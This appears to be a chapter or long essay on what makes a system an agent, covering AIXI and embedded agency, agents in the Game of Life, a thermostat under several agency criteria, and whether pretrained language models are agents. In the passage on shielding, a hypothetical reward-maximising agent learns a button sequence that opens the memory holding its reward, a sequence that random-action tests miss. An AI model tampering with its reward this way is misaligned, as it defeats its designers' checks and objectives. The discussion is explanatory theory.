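AIXI's guarantees hold for computable environments, but AIXI isn't computable. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore generally outside the class the first one considers, so neither can form a correct hypothesis about the other. Computable agents have a similar problem. A program that tests every world with a runtime of up to a million steps needs far more than a million steps to do so, so a world containing a copy of the program isn't one of the candidates.

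Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, try to bring such worlds into the class. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings. AIXI predicts only observations and rewards, while these agents also predict their own actions. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the correct ones even while other agents are learning. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Like AIXI, the resulting agent is an ideal that no ordinary computer could run.

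Predicting its own actions can change what an agent should do. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section against an exact copy of itself. If it treats the copy as part of a separate environment, it finds that defecting scores 1 more whatever the copy does, so both defect. If it instead predicts both moves together, it expects them to match. It then expects a score of −1 from cooperating and −2 from defecting, so it cooperates.

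This is evidential decision theory, in which the best action is the one you would be happiest to learn you had taken. In causal decision theory, the best action is instead to defect, because choosing to cooperate doesn't make the copy cooperate, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential reasoning as rational for embedded agents. The bare definition leads to the causal answer because it feeds different actions into the same e and compares the results, even though an exact copy of λ inside e would always make the same choice as λ.

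### Embedded agency in general

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant treat these failures as one problem. They contrast an agent that plays a video game from outside with one that is part of the world it is trying to change. The game player has fixed inputs and outputs, can in principle model the whole game, and never has to reason about itself as an object in the game. The embedded agent has none of these advantages, and the world can rearrange the parts it is made of.

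"Embedded Agency" divides the problems facing an agent that is part of its environment into four areas. Decision theory concerns how such an agent should choose. Embedded world-models concern how it can represent a world too large to fit inside it. Robust delegation is the problem of ensuring that a successor, or a modified self, pursues the same goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the agent's own parts from working against it.

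The problem of choice affects the interface most directly. The function e accepts any action after any history, so it always determines what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. But a deterministic program in a deterministic world produces only one action. It could have produced a different action only if the world had been different too, so the world's dynamics don't determine what would have followed that action.

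Orseau and Ring accept this consequence and remove actions and observations altogether. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t, and let ρ give the probabilities by which the world changes it. The value of an agent is

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,[\,\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\,]$$

where u is a utility function and γₜ is the weight of step t. Only the initial program π₁ is open to choice, up to a maximum length, and the best agent is the one whose initial program has the highest value. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define this program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice, although the programmers belong to the world as well.

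Orseau and Ring avoid the problems of self-reference in a similar way. Their definition compares agents from outside and picks the best one, whether or not it reasons about itself. They don't have to specify how an agent should reason about its own code, but the programmers still have to find the program. The formula also depends on ρ, the dynamics of our universe, and Orseau and Ring say we greatly lack insight into those dynamics.

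Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with an agent in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A live cell survives with two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life with exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as one critical pattern, its "heart", stays intact. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one expected to keep it intact for longest. Orseau and Ring warn that the boundary between this agent and its surroundings may soon blur or disappear, and they concede that hiding the interaction loop makes the agent's behaviour harder to reason about.

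### An interface inside the Game of Life

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) recover the agent-environment loop while keeping the agent inside the environment. Their environments are universal, meaning they can simulate any program, and local, meaning the same rule governs every cell and depends only on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life has both properties. The environment simulates the agent as an automaton with input cells X, output cells Y, internal cells Θ, a function u that updates the internal cells and a function π that produces the outputs.

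In Life, influence spreads by at most one cell per step. The next state of a 10-by-10 patch depends on the patch itself and the 44 cells around it, and its state two steps later depends on 96 surrounding cells. Let bᵏ(Θ) be the surrounding cells that can affect the internal cells within k steps. An ordinary interface reappears if, for some k,

$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

so that the world can influence the automaton only through its inputs. Lewandowski and colleagues then prove three things.

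1. The internal cells and the inputs together determine the internal cells k steps later. The automaton can therefore update itself with a fixed function, θ′ = u(x; θ), without reference to the rest of the grid.
2. The environment is a POMDP. Its hidden state is the whole grid, which changes by a Markov rule, but the automaton receives only the input cells. The number of possible states is infinite.
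3. The automaton acts as a policy with a memory. It chooses y = π(x; θ), and θ carries information forward, much like the agent state of a program that plays Atari games.

The inputs may include a reward but don't have to. The proof also redefines damage to an agent as a change in its internal state, θ. A glider that hits the automaton has to pass through the input cells, so it counts as an observation, and the wreckage it leaves counts as a new internal state. The functions u and π stay the same because they are only the physics of the patch of cells the automaton occupies.

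This preserves the definition but makes it very permissive. Any patch in Life meets the condition if we treat the 44 cells around it as inputs. If we also treat the cells along its edge as outputs, even an empty patch has observations, actions and a policy. The theorem shows that an embedded system can have an interface, but it doesn't help us decide which systems are agents.

### Learning in a bigger world

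Lewandowski and colleagues used this construction for a different purpose, to model the big world hypothesis. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton discussed this hypothesis in a 2024 paper. It holds that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may never have room for the best fixed policy and should keep adapting. Earlier work produced this situation by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. An embedded automaton needs no added limit, because a patch of 100 cells has only $2^{100}$ possible internal states and must eventually repeat itself under constant inputs. It may also need several steps of the world to complete one step of its own, which again violates the assumption that the agent and environment take turns.

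The paper proposes a measure called interactivity, which doesn't depend on reward. Let K be the length of the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. Interactivity is the amount by which knowing the past shortens the program for the future:

$$I = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

An agent that always does the same thing has an interactivity of about 0, because its future behavior is simple with or without knowledge of its past. Tossing 1,000 coins also scores about 0, since an agent's past doesn't help predict the tosses. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could. They also propose that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, a thesis they call speculative.

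A simple case counts against the thesis. An agent that endlessly repeats an irregular sequence of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000 after its first cycle, though nobody would say it adapts. The proof for automata doesn't exclude this agent, because the proof defines learning as any continuing change of internal state, and the agent's place in the sequence keeps changing.

Because K is uncomputable, the experiments use prediction errors instead. One copy of a predictor is frozen while another keeps learning, and the agent's score is the difference between their squared errors over the next ten steps. The agent does best by behaving in ways that are hard to predict now but easy to learn. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero, so this version of the measure requires learning by construction.

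The agent in the experiments observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network with up to four layers. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, while a ReLU network also sets negative values to zero between layers. The linear network maintained its interactivity by producing wave-like actions that changed over time. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable pattern. Making the linear network deeper increased its interactivity a lot, while making it wider helped only slightly.

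These results are more about learning algorithms than embedding, because the tests included neither the Game of Life nor any external environment. The predictor was linear in both cases, which may have favoured linear policies. Lewandowski and colleagues add that instability could explain part of the difference, because their training method differentiates through ten steps of a four-layer network, in effect 40 layers.

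### When the separation is good enough

Orseau and Ring call the traditional framework "quite successful as a working hypothesis". Hutter reports that a computable approximation of AIXI learned Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. Nothing in those games could reach the learner's code. Bodies also offer some protection, and Orseau and Ring partly credit our "protective skulls" for the survival of intelligent agents in our universe.

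A designer can leave a well-shielded agent's code out of the model because the resulting error is small. Suppose an agent earns at most 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, so that its return can't exceed 100. If the world has a one in a million chance of destroying its code at each step, and the agent earns nothing afterwards, ignoring this risk overstates its return by at most about 0.01. If the chance is one in a hundred, the error can be about 50.

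A commenter on the LessWrong post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* argues that some of the failures aren't caused by the separation between agent and environment. In the post's example, an agent can replace its own source code. The commenter expects any agent without detailed knowledge of its environment to choose a useless replacement, whether or not its theory places it inside the world. On this view, an agent does well in such a game only if its designer knew how the game worked. This is a fair point about learning, since no agent can learn from a mistake that destroys it. But a designer can build in the knowledge that the code is breakable only if the agent can represent it, and Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI can't predict changes to its own code or memory, even in principle.

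The calculation also assumes that the risk doesn't depend on what the agent does. Suppose a particular sequence of 20 presses on two buttons gives access to the memory that holds the reward. An agent that presses at random will enter it in about one in a million attempts, so a designer who tests the shielding with random actions will probably find nothing wrong. An agent that has learned how the machine works could enter it on its first attempt, and would have a reason to do so if it maximises reward.

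## A thermostat: whether agency depends on the observer's choices

In the Game of Life, even an empty patch of cells has an interface, so having one can't be enough to make something an agent. A thermostat is a harder case because it receives temperature readings, switches a heater on and off, and keeps a room near a target. Its rule, "heat if the latest reading is below 20 degrees", never changes, so like any fixed controller it is an agent under the bare definition but not under the textbook's. Both definitions classify a switch rusted in the "on" position the same way, although only the working thermostat controls the temperature.

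The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a thermostat and a rock rolling down a hill to ask which principles could decide whether a system has agency. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues answer that any such judgment depends on a set of choices made beforehand, which they call a reference frame.

### Four conditions

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" starts from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 account of agency and splits one of its conditions in two. On the resulting account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its behaviour to pursue that goal. The table gives two choices an observer could reasonably make for each condition.

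| Condition | The thermostat passes if the observer... | It fails if the observer... |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | treats the unit on the wall as a separate object | treats it as one part of the heating system, like a valve |
| Source of action | traces the heating back to the unit's switch | traces it further back, to whoever designed the switch |
| Goal | accepts any goal that fits the behaviour | accepts a goal only if it predicts better than the switching rule |
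| Adaptation | counts every change in output | counts only changes in the rule that produces the output |

The boundary is the least troubling of the four, because moving it changes which system we are discussing. A whole heating system weighs more than the unit on the wall, but nobody concludes that weight depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's result that optimal values can change with the boundary. They accept that some readers will see this condition as different in kind from the others, and say their argument doesn't rest on it alone.

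The second condition, which Barandiaran's group calls "interactional asymmetry", excludes systems that are only "pushed around by" their surroundings, a phrase from the writer Philip Ball. A bird meets the condition because it is the source of its wingbeats, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball fails because it isn't the source of its fall. According to *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), a simpler definition would instead require only that the agent do something.

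It is harder to determine whether a system has a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees as having the goal of setting the room to 20. We can even describe a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

### A reward that fits everything

A result from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward, makes this problem precise. Abel and colleagues credit it to Stuart Russell (1998) and to Andrew Ng and Russell (2000). If the reward is 0 everywhere, then for every policy π, state s and action a,

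$$q_\pi(s,a) = 0 + \gamma \cdot 0 + \gamma^2 \cdot 0 + \cdots = 0$$

If the reward is always zero, no action is better than any other, so every policy is optimal. The zero reward therefore fits a working thermostat, a broken one and a coin toss equally well. Testing the thermostat in other rooms can eliminate some rewards but never this one, because every policy is optimal under the zero reward in those rooms too.

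Researchers get around this by adding a principle for choosing among rewards, such as a preference for simple ones. Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which they cite, shows that simplicity isn't always enough.

### Whether switching on is adapting

For the fourth condition, they draw on a 1963 paper in which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued that every system is adaptive with respect to something. They also use the 2023 theorem by Abel and colleagues that any agent can be described as switching among other agents.

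For the thermostat, the set could contain "always heat" and "never heat". The thermostat then switches from one to the other whenever the room crosses 20 degrees, and it never stops switching if the weather keeps changing. But if the set also contains "heat below 20", the thermostat follows that one rule forever. An observer can always construct a set of this second kind by including the agent itself. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a policy counts as adaptive always depends on which changes in behaviour the observer thinks matter.

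This is correct, but we use the first set to determine whether the thermostat responds to the room and the second to determine whether it can acquire a new response. Someone who knows both answers has nothing more to learn about whether it "really" adapts.

### Reversing the heater

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose an experiment that could settle some of these cases. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

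Suppose an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat still switches it on below 20 degrees, and the room gets colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change in advance, they would have built one that switches it on above 20 degrees. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces.

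Their full procedure builds a causal diagram from experiments. In a simple model of the thermostat, the switch affects the room's temperature, which affects the resident's comfort. Each of these three variables also has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. The switch's mechanism is "heat below 20", the temperature's is the heater's effect on the room, and comfort's is the resident's preferred temperature. The procedure has three steps.

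1. For each pair of items, hold everything else fixed, vary one and draw an arrow if the other responds.
2. Look at each arrow from one variable's mechanism to another's. Mark it as terminal if the response continues when the first variable no longer affects anything else, but stops when the second variable no longer affects anything else.
3. Wherever there is a terminal arrow, label the variable at its start a goal and the variable at its end a decision.

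Changing the heater or the resident's preference does not change the installed thermostat's switching rule. The diagram therefore has no arrow leading to that rule, so it contains no decision and no agent.

If the experiment includes the designers, changing either how the heater works or what the resident prefers changes the thermostat's rule. The designers respond to how the heater works only because temperature affects comfort, so the arrow from the heater's workings to the rule isn't terminal. They respond to the resident's preference even though comfort affects nothing further, and they would stop responding if the switch had no effect on the room. This makes the arrow from the preference to the rule terminal, so the switch is a decision and comfort is its goal.

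### Three modellers and a thermometer

The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer that somebody builds from a blueprint.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

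They see no contradiction here. When a model omits the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism covers the whole process that produced the thermometer, including the designer's choices. All three modellers could agree about what would happen if people started measuring temperature on a different scale.

The choice of variables is open, but once someone has made it, experiments can show that a description is false. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learner with an actor and a critic, like the 1983 pole balancer. With every variable included, their procedure finds two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict rewards accurately. A coarser model with a single agent is also accurate. But a model that includes the critic's variables and treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly imply that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

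The procedure is certain to work only if agents respond optimally to every change, so they must be able to find out about each one. A person who didn't know about the rewired heater would keep switching it on in the cold, just like the thermostat. The procedure also treats decisions that serve one shared goal as belonging to one agent, so in the climbing game, where two players receive the same payoff, it would find one agent instead of two. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this.

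### Goal or mechanism

Dennett's own answer was that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful. In what he called the intentional stance, we predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, we predict it from physics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" description names a goal and predicts the actions that serve it, with some allowance for mistakes. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

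$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the goal-based descriptions give to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the mechanical ones.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. The device descriptions predict each move from the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. The agent descriptions assume that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score is better.

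| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Changes balloons midway, if goals can't change | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changes balloons midway, if goals can change | 64.5 | 30.3 |

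The last two rows describe the same path. It looks like a device's path to an observer who assumes that goals are permanent, and like an agent's to one who doesn't. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective.

They place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "heat if the temperature is below the target" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the target". Under their formulas, a small change in the observer's assumptions can reverse the result. Suppose an observer sees ten readings just below 20 degrees and ten just above, and the thermostat responds correctly every time. A device description that learns one response for each kind of reading gives this behaviour a probability of 1/121. The goal of keeping the room near 20 gives it 1/21, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 85%. But if the observer starts with ten equally likely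 targets (12, 14 and so on up to 30), only one of which fits, that probability falls to 37%.

Now suppose the thermostat's switch is stuck on and the readings are the same. The device description still gives 1/121. But the five targets above 20 all require heating every time, so the probability of an agent is 74%, twice that for the working thermostat. A few readings above 30 would correct the mistake, because the stuck switch would keep the heat on.

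This example supports an objection from Kenton and colleagues. They point out that the method considers only what a system actually does, so behaviour that suits a goal by accident can produce a misleading result. They add that when there are few possible behaviours, a mechanical description is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

The method does handle the zero reward, though. That reward is consistent with any behaviour, but it predicts patterned behaviour poorly. If every action is equally good, the best prediction is a coin toss, which gives the thermostat's 20 responses a probability of about one in a million.

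The two tests also give different results for systems that have stopped learning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. By their standard, there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the network, but it would normally fail the test in *Discovering Agents* because its policy is frozen.

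### Influence in both directions

Three months after *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, the same sixteen researchers suggested a simpler criterion. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its observations influence its actions and its actions influence its observations. They call the first kind of influence plasticity and the second empowerment. Over a whole run in one environment, plasticity is

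$$\sum_i I(O_{1:i-1};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the information that past observations give about the next action, beyond what past actions already give. Empowerment is the corresponding sum for the influence of actions on observations.

Nothing the stuck thermostat receives affects what it does, so it has zero plasticity and isn't an agent. Suppose the working thermostat's next reading is warm 75% of the time if the heater is on and 25% of the time if the heater is off. Its plasticity is then about 0.81 bits per step, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

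The thermostat's empowerment depends on which version of the measure we use. One version takes the maximum over all the controllers that could replace the thermostat and gives about 0.19 bits per step, which a controller that switches at random would achieve. The other version considers only the actual thermostat and gives zero. Past readings already determine each of its actions, so the actions add no information about what comes next. If a faulty contact in the thermostat reversed one action in ten, its empowerment under this second version would rise to 0.07 bits per step, and it would qualify as an agent because of the fault.

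Abel and colleagues discuss the reverse of this problem, in which a deterministic environment gives every agent zero plasticity. They suggest that measuring influence on the agent's memory instead of its actions could help.

The criterion is also symmetric. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. So if the thermostat passes, the room does too. This is reasonable in their example of two poker players, where each player is the other's environment. But it means the criterion can't be used to distinguish a thermostat from the room it heats, as Barandiaran's interactional asymmetry was meant to be.

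### Whether every frame is equally good

Abel and colleagues describe their case for frames as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame to future work. In physics, a reference frame comes with rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's. Two people who measure different speeds for the same train can use these rules to check that they agree about its motion. Without such rules for agency, we can't easily tell whether two judgments about a thermostat conflict or describe the same facts. The three models of the thermometer are a small example of what a conversion might look like.

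The argument is also less general than its conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim that for "nearly all" systems, the choice of frame affects whether the system counts as having a goal. They claim the same about adaptation for "many" systems, and about the source of action only for some. These claims don't show that a rock and a person are as open to interpretation as a thermostat. Abel and colleagues could reply that a measurement requires a frame even when every sensible frame gives the same answer. That is true, but it makes frame-dependence a much weaker claim.

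Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary, but having to choose a frame doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Someone who plans to replace a heater with an air conditioner needs to know whether the thermostat can adapt to the change. This purpose determines the boundary and the kind of adaptation that matters, and the thermostat can't adapt in that way. Someone who wants to predict tonight's temperature can treat the same thermostat as an agent with a target of 20 degrees, and the prediction will be right as long as the thermostat works. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing frames, though they consider it unclear which principles are defensible.

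Reinforcement learning offers little help with this choice because its theory is mostly about environments, an imbalance that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* calls the "environment spotlight". Researchers have developed block, linear, factored and object-oriented versions of the MDP, but struggle to define even the difference between agents that use a model of the world and agents that don't. The paper calls for a standard model of an agent and for axioms that describe important kinds of agents.

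An MDP also depends on a choice, since the modeller decides what to include in the state. But the state must satisfy the Markov property, and a modeller can discover from wrong predictions that it doesn't. Abel and colleagues give no comparable condition for a reference frame, so an observer who chooses a bad one has no standard way to find out.

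## A pretrained next-token predictor: whether it counts as an agent

Someone who asks whether a language model is an agent also has to choose a frame, which includes deciding whether to look at the model during training or during use. A next-token predictor is a language model trained only to continue a fixed corpus of text, one token at a time. During training it learns, but it can't affect its input. When people later use it to write, its output affects its later input, but its weights no longer change. The textbook agent learns from the results of its actions, but this model learns and acts at different times.

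### Training on a finished text

Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total

$$\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the corpus contains "the cat sat on the mat", and after "the cat sat on the" the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.6 and "mat" 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and training makes "mat" more likely. The model's next input is "mat" regardless of what it predicted.

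In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich distinguish this kind of feedback from the kind an agent gets. In supervised learning, the learner receives inputs from a fixed distribution along with the correct outputs. Their example of reinforcement learning is a person walking around with a mobile phone to find better reception. The signal indicator shows how good the reception is at the current spot, but not where to go or even in which direction. The person can only tell whether a spot is the best by comparing it with others, so they have to try some worse ones.

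The difference matters a great deal when there are many options. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, one sentence from the corpus is enough to identify "mat" as the right answer. A learner that guessed at random and was told only "right" or "wrong" would need 40,000 guesses on average. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) want to replace next-token training with reinforcement learning, but they consider it infeasible to start from scratch on natural language because the vocabulary is so large, so they propose starting with synthetic tasks that use fewer tokens.

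### When the loop closes

To generate text, the software around the model draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so the model's output becomes part of its next input. The table shows whether each of the two situations meets the clauses of the definition.

| Clause | In training | When writing |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The guess affects nothing the model receives | The model controls its next token |
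| Reward | None, only a loss based on the right answer | None |
| State | The preceding text, up to a maximum length | The same, including the model's own output |
| Turns | The next token waits for the guess | The text waits for each token |
| Other agents | Authors who have finished writing | Users who may reply and adapt |
| Separation from the world | A fixed formula changes the weights | The weights stay fixed |
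| Learning from consequences | Learning without consequences | Consequences without changes to the weights |

The bare definition counts a next-token predictor as an agent if its actions are tokens, because the model is then a function from histories to action probabilities. This holds even during training if we count a sampled guess as an action, because an environment function that ignores the action is still a function. The textbook definition requires a learner that seeks reward, so it excludes the model both during and after training.

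Closing the loop also exposes the model to its own mistakes. Barto and Dietterich describe a program that learns to steer by copying a good driver. The recordings never show a car with its wheels off the road, so after one bad turn the program is in a situation it has never learned about. They point out that the program could be 99.99% correct on the driver's data and still crash. If a writing model makes a comparable mistake on one token in 10,000, it has only a 37% chance of producing 10,000 tokens without one. But a corpus contains people's mistakes and corrections, so a writing model may recover from a mistake more easily than the driving program.

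### Reading its own guess as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) identified a subtler problem, which arises even if the model predicts the data perfectly. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. An expert with inside information picks the correct door 90% of the time. The model is trained on the expert's choices without access to that information.

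As a forecaster, the model works well. Before the expert chooses, it gives each door 0.5. If the expert picks left, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize left} \mid \text{pick left}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

Now the model has to choose. It still gives each door a probability of 0.5, so it picks at random, and picks left. The word "left" enters the context, and because it looks just like an expert's choice, the model now gives "prize left" a probability of 0.9. The correct probability is still 0.5, because a random pick carries no information about the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

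The delusion grows with repetition. If the model has to pick again before anyone opens a door, it repeats "left" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a second "left" raises its confidence in the left door to about 0.99. The delusion also counteracts real evidence. If, after the first pick, someone gives the hint "right", and such hints are correct 80% of the time, the model should give the left door a probability of 0.2, but it gives 0.69.

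The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a). The expert's pick is evidence because the location of the prize helped to cause it. Nothing about the prize caused the model's pick, so the calculation should leave out the probability that an expert would have made it:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Here θ is the location of the prize and o is what the model observes after acting. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for the two doors still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Before any observation, the probability for each door stays at 0.5. The model can then learn from the effects of its action but not from having taken it.

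Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a model treats its own pulls as the expert's, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best arm, relative to any other arm, by six. A failure to pay should only divide those odds by three, so the model's odds on an arm double even when the pull fails.

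In three runs of 20 pulls, the model that treated its actions as ordinary evidence settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. The model that treated them as interventions tried more arms early on and, in each of its three runs, chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten pulls. These six runs only illustrate the effect, which the arithmetic explains.

The reinforcement learning interface prevents an agent from confusing its own actions with observations. The environment function takes the action as an input, so the agent never has to estimate the action's probability. A next-token predictor uses one kind of symbol for everything, so a word it wrote is represented the same way as a word somebody else wrote.

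The next-token predictor goes wrong because its model of who is acting is false, not because it uses conditioning. An agent that correctly modeled itself as a random picker would also get 0.5 from Bayes' rule. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent's own choice is evidence about the copy's, because the same code produces both moves.

### Why the corpus can't fix it

Ortega and colleagues describe a form of training that fixes this problem. The model chooses an action, and then an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals the right one. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, while the model's own action stays in its history. After enough of this training, the model can adapt correctly to each new task without further changes to its weights.

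This requires an expert who is available while the model acts. A recording isn't enough, because if the model picks left where the recorded expert picked right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with "left" may come from a day when the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues stress that more data don't solve this, since the hidden cause affects every recording. Someone has to add assumptions about what the experts knew.

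If the context reveals the location of the prize, the expert's choice adds no information and the delusion disappears. The problem is worst when the people who wrote the corpus knew things that the context leaves out. Ortega and colleagues give the invented example of a restaurant chatbot that keeps offering cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it twice. They also warn that if a model's output is added to the corpus, retraining on it will confirm the model's errors.

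They still call pretrained language models agents, and treat the people who write prompts as part of the environment. They are right under the bare definition, which requires only a function, even a deluded one. But one could reasonably require an agent to treat its own actions differently from other events, and pretraining alone doesn't train a model to do that.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton sets a higher bar than the bare definition. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he called having a goal the essence of intelligence and described anything without one as just a "behaving system", a phrase that fits the bare definition well. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction is a goal, Sutton replied, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

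He argues that without a goal, no reply is better than any other, so the model can get no feedback on whether its choice was good. He also argues that the model doesn't learn from what happens. It was trained on examples of what people wrote, which it never receives in ordinary use, and a user's unexpected reply doesn't change it.

Sutton's claim about goals is strongest for training, where the model has no influence. For a model in use, the objection has to be that nobody has supplied a standard for judging its replies. Patel pointed out that developers do supply one when they train models further to solve mathematical problems, and Sutton agreed that those models in some way have the goal of finding a proof. He didn't think this extended to learning about the physical world, where a system has to discover the consequences of its actions.

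Sutton also said that the models make no prediction about how a user will respond. Patel answered that you can ask them for one. A more direct reply is that a next-token predictor assigns probabilities to every token in a conversation, including the user's. Sutton's better point is that a surprising response has no lasting effect on the model. If a user answers a polite question with an insult, the insult enters the context and changes the model's next sentence, but the model starts the next conversation unchanged.

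Patel counted adaptation within a conversation as a kind of learning, as when a model abandons one approach to a mathematical problem and tries another. Ortega and colleagues also describe how a model with fixed weights can follow an adaptive policy. Whether this counts as learning depends on which policies we compare it with, as it did for the robot that stopped risking its battery after three rescues. Sutton reasonably requires a change that outlasts the conversation, but this makes the model's status depend partly on how long a conversation can last.

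The two also disagreed about imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that people in the Arctic learn to hunt seals by copying their elders, because nobody could work out all the steps alone. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error. A hunter who learned everything by copying still wants the seal and notices when it escapes, so learning by imitation doesn't by itself disqualify the language model as an agent. The model's lack of anything comparable to the hunter's interest in the result does count against it.

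Silver and Sutton (2025) build on this criticism in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where they forecast that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience, after a period in which progress came from human data. The forecast continues the theme of Sutton's 2019 essay, which The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises as the claim that the biggest advances come from machines that improve themselves with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge. The forecast is about which method will produce the most capable systems, so it could come true even if pretrained models already count as agents.

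Commenters on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* questioned the need for a goal or a reward. One noted that an intelligent servant could pursue someone else's goals. Another argued that a system which only minimises prediction errors still learns powerful abstractions, because it has to compress its data. Both are good replies to a claim about intelligence, but they help less with agency, since a system could understand a great deal without ever acting.

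### A simulator of agents

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, attributes agency to the characters a model writes rather than to the model itself. It compares the predictor to the laws of physics, and the characters to things governed by those laws. The predictor produces whatever the text so far makes likely. In a story about a thief trying to escape a detective, it writes both characters without sharing either one's goal.

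Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a related argument in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They considered a game of twenty questions in which the model has to think of an object and answer questions about it. Unlike a person, the model doesn't pick an object at the start. If you rerun its final answer, you may get a different object each time, all consistent with the earlier answers. They therefore described the model as holding many possible characters at once and narrowing them down as the text goes on.

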